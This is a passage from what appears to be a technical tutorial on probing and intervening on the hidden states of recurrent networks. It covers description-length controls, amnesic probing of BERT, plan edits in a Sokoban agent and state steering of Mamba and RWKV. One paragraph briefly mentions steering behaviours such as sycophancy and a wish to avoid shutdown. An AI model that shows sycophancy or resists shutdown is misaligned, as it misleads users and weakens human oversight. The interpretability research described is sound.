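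They repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a probe of two hidden layers. On ELMo's word vectors, before the first LSTM layer, the probe predicted random tags better than real ones (96.3% against 93.7%). But the online code took 302 kilobits for the random tags and only 173 for the real ones. On the first LSTM layer, it took 515 kilobits for the random tags and 96 for the real ones. Without the states, encoding either set of tags would take about 5,100 kilobits. Across ten versions of the probe, accuracy on the word vectors was higher for the random tags in eight, while the description length was always shorter for the real ones.

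Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a copy whose recurrent layers had random weights. In the first layer, the probe's accuracy on part of speech was 97.8% for the trained model and 95.7% for the random one, while the online codes took 192 and 294 kilobits. They report generally shorter codes for the trained model, but on the task of deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing, its variational code for the second layer was slightly longer (56.8 kilobits against 54.3). The online code was still shorter for the trained model.

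Description length still depends on the type of probe, how it is trained and how the data are divided into blocks, so only lengths calculated in the same way are comparable. The other controls are still needed, because a label that is obvious from the current input will also have a short code. For time series, each block should consist of whole trajectories. Otherwise, earlier blocks contain the labels of neighbouring timesteps, and a flexible probe can use them to shorten the code for the remaining labels.

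### What a low score can mean

Braun calls a negative probing result weak evidence of absence, because it shows only that the property is not linearly decodable where the researcher looked. The state may lack the property or encode it nonlinearly, the probe may have had too little data, or the labels may be poor.

A more flexible probe can test for nonlinear coding. In *Refit the Probe*, adding a hidden layer to the probe raised its accuracy from 0.804 to 0.852 on one Mamba layer, but lowered it from 0.560 to 0.525 on a transformer trained on a different kind of label. A flexible probe can represent nearly everything a linear probe can, so when it does worse on held-out data, it has usually overfitted or trained badly.

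Some of Zhang and Bowman's autoencoders had to reproduce a whole sentence from the encoder's final state, and they did so almost perfectly. Yet probes identified neighbouring words less well from the autoencoders' states than from those of untrained networks. The autoencoders had probably stored many of these words in a form that the probes could not easily decode. The evidence is not conclusive, because the encoders read each sentence in both directions, and one direction could carry a word that the other had lost.

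A researcher can check whether the probe had enough data by refitting it on half of the training trajectories. If the score drops noticeably, more data would probably raise the full-data score. Poor labels limit the score however much data there is. If random measurement error makes up 40% of the variance of the labels, even a probe that predicts the true quantity perfectly cannot score above 0.60. Labels misaligned by a few timesteps also limit the score when the quantity changes quickly.

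The evidence that a network does not encode a quantity is stronger if the same procedure succeeds on a network known to encode it. Leeftink and colleagues' experiment provides this check. The LSTM scored 0.727 for the co-state when trained on reward alone and 0.932 with co-state training. Both scores came from the same kind of probe and the same optimal co-states, so poor labels or too little data are unlikely to explain the lower one, though the reward-only network may still encode the co-state nonlinearly.

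### Which control each claim needs

| Claim | Control |
|---|---|
| The score reflects the state, not what the probe memorised | The same probe on random labels with the same structure as the real ones |
| Training produced the result | The same probe on several networks with their initial random weights |
| The state adds something to the recent inputs | A linear and a nonlinear probe on those inputs, with and without the state |
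| The state encodes this quantity and not just a correlated one | A linear and a nonlinear probe on the correlated quantity, with and without the state |
| The result holds for new sequences | Training and test sets split by whole trajectory, with error bars from resampling trajectories |
| One network makes the quantity easier to read than another | Description length, or scores with different amounts of training data |
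| The state does not contain the quantity | A more flexible probe, more data, a check of the labels, and a network known to encode the quantity |

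## Does the network use what the probe finds?

Controls make a probe's score a better guide to what information the state contains. To find out whether the network uses that information, researchers change the state and check whether later outputs change as predicted.

### Information a network can ignore

Take a linear network with the update $h_t = A h_{t-1} + c\,x_t$ and the output $q \cdot h_t$. Adding a vector $\delta$ to the state changes the output $j$ steps later by

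$$q \cdot A^j \delta$$

The network ignores $\delta$ if this is zero at $j = 0$ and at every later step. Zero at $j = 0$ alone is not enough, because the recurrent weights may later carry the change to where the output layer reads it. For example, the delay line whose output reads only its first unit ignores all its older inputs.

Training does little to clear such information out, because the training error stays the same whether or not an ignored direction carries something.

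For networks of any kind, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, define a behavioural null-space, the set of changes $v$ for which

$$\psi(h + v) = \psi(h)$$

for every state $h$ under consideration, where $\psi$ is the rest of the computation. In a recurrent network, $\psi$ has to include all later timesteps and every sequence of inputs that could follow.

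A network can also make a mistake even when its state contains the answer. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) describes a bidirectional LSTM that learned to supply the missing suffixes of Basque words. When it predicted the wrong suffix, probes could still largely decode the information it needed to predict the right one. These probes had two hidden layers, so they may have extracted information that the network's own output layer could not.

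### The smallest edit that moves a probe's reading

A linear probe's reading is $w \cdot h + b$. Adding $\delta$ to the state changes it by $w \cdot \delta$, so an edit that raises the reading by $d$ must satisfy $w \cdot \delta = d$. Many edits do. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$|d| = |w \cdot \delta| \le |w|\,|\delta|$$

so none of them can be shorter than $|d|/|w|$. Only an edit parallel to $w$ is that short, and it is

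$$\delta = \frac{d\,w}{|w|^2}$$

With $w = (3, 4)$ and $d = 5$, $|w|^2$ is 25 and the edit is $(0.6, 0.8)$. It has length 1 and raises the reading by 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. Changing only the second component would take an edit of 1.25, and changing only the first would take 1.67. If the researcher standardised the components before fitting the probe, the edit applies to the standardised values, so each of its components must be multiplied by the matching standard deviation to get the change in the original values.

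The test then has five steps:

1. Run the network on a sequence and record its outputs.
2. Write down how the outputs should change if the quantity were higher by $d$.
3. Run the network again, add $\delta$ to the state at the chosen step, and feed in the same later inputs.
4. Compare the change in the outputs with the prediction.
5. Repeat the run with random directions of the same length.

In the network trained on British rivers, a researcher could add soil moisture to the cell state just before a storm. If the network uses soil moisture, it should then predict a higher flow after the storm, since wet soil absorbs less rain. Removing soil moisture should lower the predicted flow.

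Random edits show how much an arbitrary disturbance of that size changes the outputs. In a state with 650 components, a random edit typically moves the probe's reading only about 4% as far as the minimal edit does. This is a fairly weak control, because many random directions may have little effect on the outputs. An edit along another probe's direction is a stricter control, because it should also change the outputs, but in a different way.

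#### Small edits can change other quantities

The smallest edit that changes a probe's reading can also change other quantities the network stores. In an earlier example, one cell held soil moisture plus temperature, and another held temperature alone. A probe with $w = (1, -1)$ reads soil moisture exactly. To raise the reading by 1, the minimal edit adds $(0.5, -0.5)$, which also lowers the stored temperature by 0.5. If the predicted river flow then changes, either quantity could be responsible.

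An alternative is to look for the edit that is smallest relative to the natural variation of the states. If $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, it is

$$\delta = \frac{d\,\Sigma w}{w \cdot \Sigma w}$$

When soil moisture and temperature are independent and have equal variance, this gives $(1, 0)$, which raises soil moisture by 1 and leaves temperature unchanged. But if the two are correlated in the data, the edit changes both. For example, if wet soil usually goes with cold weather, the edit will make the state colder as well as wetter.

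A network may also store the same quantity twice. Ridge regression spreads its weight over both copies, so the edit changes both. A probe with an absolute-value penalty may read only one copy, and the edit then leaves the other unchanged. If the outputs barely respond, the network may be using the copy that the edit missed.

### Correcting grammatical number in an LSTM

Giulianelli and colleagues directly tested whether the LSTM language model whose probes they had transferred between timesteps uses the information those probes find. They first compared sentences in which the model gave the correct verb a higher probability than the wrong one with sentences in which it did the reverse. Averaged over timesteps, probes on the second layer's cell state identified grammatical number with 91% accuracy in the first group and 65% in the second.

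The researchers fitted a separate probe at each timestep. In sentences the network got wrong, the probes were already less accurate at the subject and the word after it, before any misleading noun had appeared. The researchers therefore chose to intervene at the subject.

They paused the model after the subject and applied four probes, one each for the hidden and cell states of both layers. They then moved each state slightly in the direction that reduced its probe's error. For a logistic probe that gives the plural a probability $p$, this edit is

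$$\delta = \eta\,(y - p)\,w$$

where $y$ is 1 for a plural and 0 for a singular, and $\eta$ was 0.5. It has the same direction as the minimal edit, but its size depends on the probe's error, so it hardly changes a state that the probe already reads correctly. After the edit, the model processed the rest of the sentence as usual.

| Sentences | Correct verb preferred, no edit | With edit |
|---|---|---|
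| Original | 78.1% | 85.4% |
| Nonsense variants | 70.7% | 75.6% |

The test's nonsense variants replace words with random ones of the same grammatical type. Before the edit, the model slightly preferred "suggest" in "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests". After the edit, it clearly preferred "suggests", while its predictions for the words between "estimate" and the verb barely changed.

This is good evidence that the model's choice of verb depends on the directions the probes read. The model evidently carried the correction forward, since the edit also raised the accuracy of probes at later timesteps, including probes on the gates, which the researchers had not edited.

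However, the test contains only 41 original sentences and nine variants of each, so the gains amount to about three original sentences and 18 of the 369 variants. Giulianelli and colleagues also report no random edits of the same length for comparison. Because the edit uses the correct answer, the higher accuracy does not mean that they built a better language model. Another useful test would be to push the state towards the wrong number and check that errors become more common.

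### Removing a property

Instead of changing a quantity, a researcher can try to erase it and see whether the network gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, do this by iterative nullspace projection. They train a linear classifier for the property and remove the direction it uses from every vector:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{|w|^2}\,w$$

Subtracting the component of $h$ along $w$ is the smallest change to $h$ that makes $w \cdot h$ zero. With $w = (3, 4)$ and $h = (2, 1)$, the result is $(0.8, -0.6)$. A new classifier may still find the property in the remaining directions, so the procedure is repeated until a classifier does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.

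They applied the method to BERT, a transformer, so the experiment does not test memory. The table shows results for BERT's final vectors when BERT could see the word it had to predict. Its accuracy was about 94% before anything was removed.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
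| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, broad | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe can decode but the network does not appear to use. Always guessing the most common label gives about 59% accuracy, so the probes found a good deal of information, but removing it did not lower word accuracy. The result for grammatical relations is much harder to interpret because BERT's vectors have 768 components, and hardly any network would work well after losing 738 directions.

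Even the result for phrase boundaries depends on the setting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing one boundary property lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing the other lowered it to 56.2%. Random removal lowered it less, to 57.5% and 57.3%. Removing the properties from some middle layers also reduced accuracy, so the network may use phrase boundaries earlier and leave a trace of them in its final vectors.

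#### Removal can damage other information

Elazar and colleagues also checked whether they had removed only the intended property. They gave the model the correct labels back as extra inputs and retrained its output layer. Accuracy returned to 97.3% for broad part of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also removed other useful information.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) raise a more fundamental objection in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. If a property is correlated with the network's task, a probe for the property will tend to use task features too. They prove that this can happen with classifiers that maximise the margin between two categories, even when the property's own features predict it perfectly. Projection then mixes the two kinds of features.

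A state with two components shows how. Let the first component, $m$, be the feature the network needs for its task, and let the second, $p$, be a property it ignores. Its output depends only on the sign of $m$. If the probe for $p$ has the slanted weights $(1, 2)$ instead of $(0, 1)$, removing its direction turns the first component into

$$m' = 0.8m - 0.4p$$

For $m = 1$ and $p = 3$, this is −0.4, so the network now gives the wrong answer. Its accuracy falls even though it did not depend on $p$ until the removal.

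Kumar and colleagues tested this on text classifiers they had trained not to use a chosen property. In one artificial task, the classifier had to detect number words, and the property was sentence length. Repeated projection eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance (50%). On real texts, accuracy also fell to chance or below 60% in most conditions where the property and the task were correlated. Stopping early did not solve the problem. In one condition of the artificial task, changing the sentence length already shifted the classifier's predicted probabilities by about 25% when accuracy began to drop.

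Elazar and colleagues' random control does not rule out this objection, because random directions are not especially likely to contain task features. But the objection mainly concerns drops in accuracy, and it does not explain why removing phrase boundaries had no effect. Researchers can reduce the problem by training the probe on data in which the property and the task are uncorrelated. They can also run the same removal on a network known to ignore the property, where the removal should not hurt performance.

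#### The property can come back

Projection removes only what a linear classifier can find, so nonlinear traces of a property may remain. When Elazar and colleagues removed broad part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers scored only 5.7 to 12.7 points below their usual accuracy. The later layers had recovered much of it, either from such traces or from the neighbouring words. So even if the outputs stay the same after removal, the network may have reconstructed the property and used it.

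In a recurrent network, later inputs can also restore a property that a researcher has removed from the state. For example, if the researcher removes information about soil moisture, a week of rain in the inputs will lead the network to represent the soil as wet.

#### Removing position from a video model

*RIGIDBENCH* (Jain and Wu, 2026) adds a better control. It studies Wan 2.2, which generates videos by gradually removing noise from all frames together and therefore has no recurrent state. Jain and Wu gave the model noisy versions of simulated scenes, such as falling and colliding objects, and averaged its vectors over the region each object occupied. Linear probes could read an object's position and contacts from the first layer onwards, but its velocity and orientation only weakly.

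They then removed the position directions, again by iterative projection. As controls, they removed either a random subspace of equal dimension or principal components scaled to remove the same variance. Removing the position directions raised the model's denoising error far more than either control did. The second control is needed because high-variance directions may be important whatever they encode.

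The model's computation therefore depends on the directions that carry position. The experiment does not show that the computation depends on position alone, because Kumar and colleagues' objection still applies. An object's position in the picture also affects its lighting, its apparent size and what it touches. A more specific test would shift the encoded position and check whether the object appears in the new place.

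### Changing the plan of a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small maze onto target squares. Boxes cannot be pulled, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a Sokoban agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. The agent has three LSTM layers whose cell states are laid out like the 8 × 8 board, with 32 numbers per square. The network updates its state three times before each move.

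For each square, they trained linear probes on these 32 numbers to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all. Other probes predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square. The probes did much better than probes trained on the visible board. The predictions for all squares together form a map of what the agent is going to do.

To test whether the agent follows this map, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. At every step, they added the probe's weight vector for "never" to the squares on the short route. They also added the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route until the agent had taken it. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates over 200 levels of each type, with standard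 deviations across five random probes for the controls.

| Layer | Agent's route: probe vectors | Random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% ± 32.7 | 56.2% | 31.5% ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% ± 36.8 | 72.7% | 30.9% ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% ± 37.9 | 80.6% | 4.1% ± 5.4 |

The random vectors, scaled to about the same length, worked surprisingly often. Any strong disturbance along the short route may keep the agent away from it, so the success rates would be hard to judge without this control. The probe vectors did better in every case, though the difference was small for boxes in the first layer.

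A second experiment is more convincing, because damage to the state could hardly explain its result. Bush and colleagues designed 200 levels that the agent always failed when it had to move at once. It pushed a box into the entrance of a corridor it still needed to enter. When it had to wait a few steps first, it solved most of the levels. Adding vectors for the right plan let it solve levels without waiting. In the second layer, vectors for the agent's own path worked well, but vectors for the box's path did no better than random ones.

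The strength of the edit also mattered. Weak edits had little effect. Very strong edits also failed, probably because they produced states unlike any the agent normally has.

These experiments show that the agent uses its encoded plan, but they provide little evidence about memory. The agent sees the whole board at every step, so it can work out a plan again. The researchers also reapplied part of the edit at every step, so the edit's success does not show that the state would have kept it otherwise.

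### Steering Mamba and RWKV through their states

Engineers steer language models by adding a vector that makes a chosen behaviour more likely. Paulo and colleagues extended this method to the recurrent states of Mamba and RWKV. For each layer, they averaged the states after answers that show a behaviour and the states after answers that do not:

$$\delta = m\,(\bar{s}_{\text{with}} - \bar{s}_{\text{without}})$$

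The multiplier $m$, usually between −3 and 3, sets the strength and sign of the edit. If a least-squares probe distinguishes two groups of states, the covariance-adjusted edit points exactly along the difference between the groups' averages.

Paulo and colleagues used two-choice questions about seven behaviours, including sycophancy and a wish to avoid being shut down. Adding the vector to the state changed the answers of both models. Adding vectors to both the state and the activations that pass from layer to layer had a slightly larger effect than changing either alone, but the effect was mostly smaller than the two separate effects combined. They suggest that changing the activations already changes the state.

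For Mamba, steering through the activations alone changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 and had almost no effect on sycophancy or refusal. Even these figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the layer with the largest effect for each multiplier. The main text describes no comparison with random vectors.

They also asked RWKV for a story about dogs. Just before it began to answer, they added to its state the difference between the states for "Use French" and "Write in English". RWKV wrote the story in French.

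The state may not have retained the edit throughout the story. A language model takes its own output as input, so once it had written a few words of French, those words made more French likely, even if nothing of the edit was left. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could feed the edited model an English story and measure how long French words remain more probable than they would be without the edit.

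### Later inputs can overwrite an edit

An edit to the hidden state can fade just as an input does. If an edit does not change the outputs 50 steps later, the network may still have used the quantity earlier, or it may use a more recent value. Some networks replace the edited value immediately. The blind navigation agents, for example, receive their position at every step, so an edit to their current position may last for only one step.

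To measure how long an edit to the hidden state lasts, a researcher can keep applying a probe after the edit and see when its reading returns to the unedited value, as Giulianelli and colleagues did. The probe applied at each timestep should be trained on hidden states from that timestep.

In an LSTM, an edit to the hidden state $h_t$ can last only by changing the next step's gates and candidate content, whereas an edit to the cell state $c_t$ passes directly through the forget gates. Editing only $c_t$ leaves $h_t$ inconsistent with it, so the researcher should recompute $h_t$ from the edited cell state before continuing.

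Repeating the edit at every step, as in the Sokoban experiments, keeps the network from overwriting it. The experiment tests whether the network uses the quantity when it is present, but no longer tests whether the network would have retained it.

### An edit can create a state the network never reaches

Every component of an LSTM's hidden state lies between −1 and 1. If an edit adds 0.8 to a component that is at 0.7, no input could produce the result. It is harder to notice when each value is possible on its own but the combination is not. Grant and colleagues give the example of states that fill a circle of radius $r$. Taking the first coordinate from one state and the second from another can give a point outside the circle, $r\sqrt{2}$ from its centre.

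Such states can produce misleading results. In one of Grant and colleagues' small constructed networks, adding the difference between two groups' averages changes the answer from B to A as intended. For one of the two B states, the change comes from a unit that is silent for every natural state. This tells us nothing about how the network normally arrives at A. (They conclude that the edit works only through this unit, but by their own figures the other B state changes through a unit that natural A states also use.)

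They also show that an edit can have hidden effects. In an extended version of the network, the edited state gives the expected answer in some contexts but an entirely different answer, C, in others where C would not normally occur. In a recurrent network, the later inputs are the context, so an edit that looks harmless for ten steps could change the output when an unusual input arrives.

Grant and colleagues found that three common methods of intervention produced unnatural states in language models. They studied transformers and small artificial networks, so it is unclear how serious the problem is in recurrent networks. Over the next few steps, a recurrent network might move an unnatural state back towards normal ones or further away from them.

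A standard check is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a state lies from the average relative to the natural variation:

$$D = \sqrt{(h - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)}$$

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing reward models, flags edited states with a distance above 2. This threshold is far too low for states with many components. If natural states with 64 components follow a Gaussian distribution, their distances are typically about 8, so the check would flag nearly all of them. A better check compares the edited state's distance with those of unedited states taken from new sequences.

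The distance can also miss impossible states. In an earlier example, a unit always settles near 0.995 or −0.995, and its average is about 0. An edit that sets this unit to 0 has a distance of about 0, although the unit never settles there.

Copying a complete state from another sequence avoids the problem, since the network did reach that state. But the state contains everything the network carries forward, so replacing all of it has the same effect as replacing the earlier inputs. The procedure is then a perturbation test, which can isolate one quantity only if the two sequences differ in nothing else.

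### Effects may appear many steps later

In the copying task, changing the stored symbols may have no effect on the network's outputs until the marker appears. Similarly, in a delay line of 11 units whose output comes from the last unit, an edit to the first unit doesn't affect the output for ten steps, then changes it once.

Researchers therefore need to follow the outputs until the information could matter, and to choose sequences in which it does. Whether an English subject is singular or plural has little effect on a following "of" but a great effect on a verb five words later. Similarly, extra soil moisture may hardly change a river's predicted flow until it rains.

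If a researcher compares the outputs at 100 steps after an edit, some may well change in the predicted direction by chance. The researcher can reduce this risk by naming one step in advance, such as the step at the verb. If that is impossible, the researcher should compare the edit's largest effect across all the steps with the largest effect of each random edit across the same steps.
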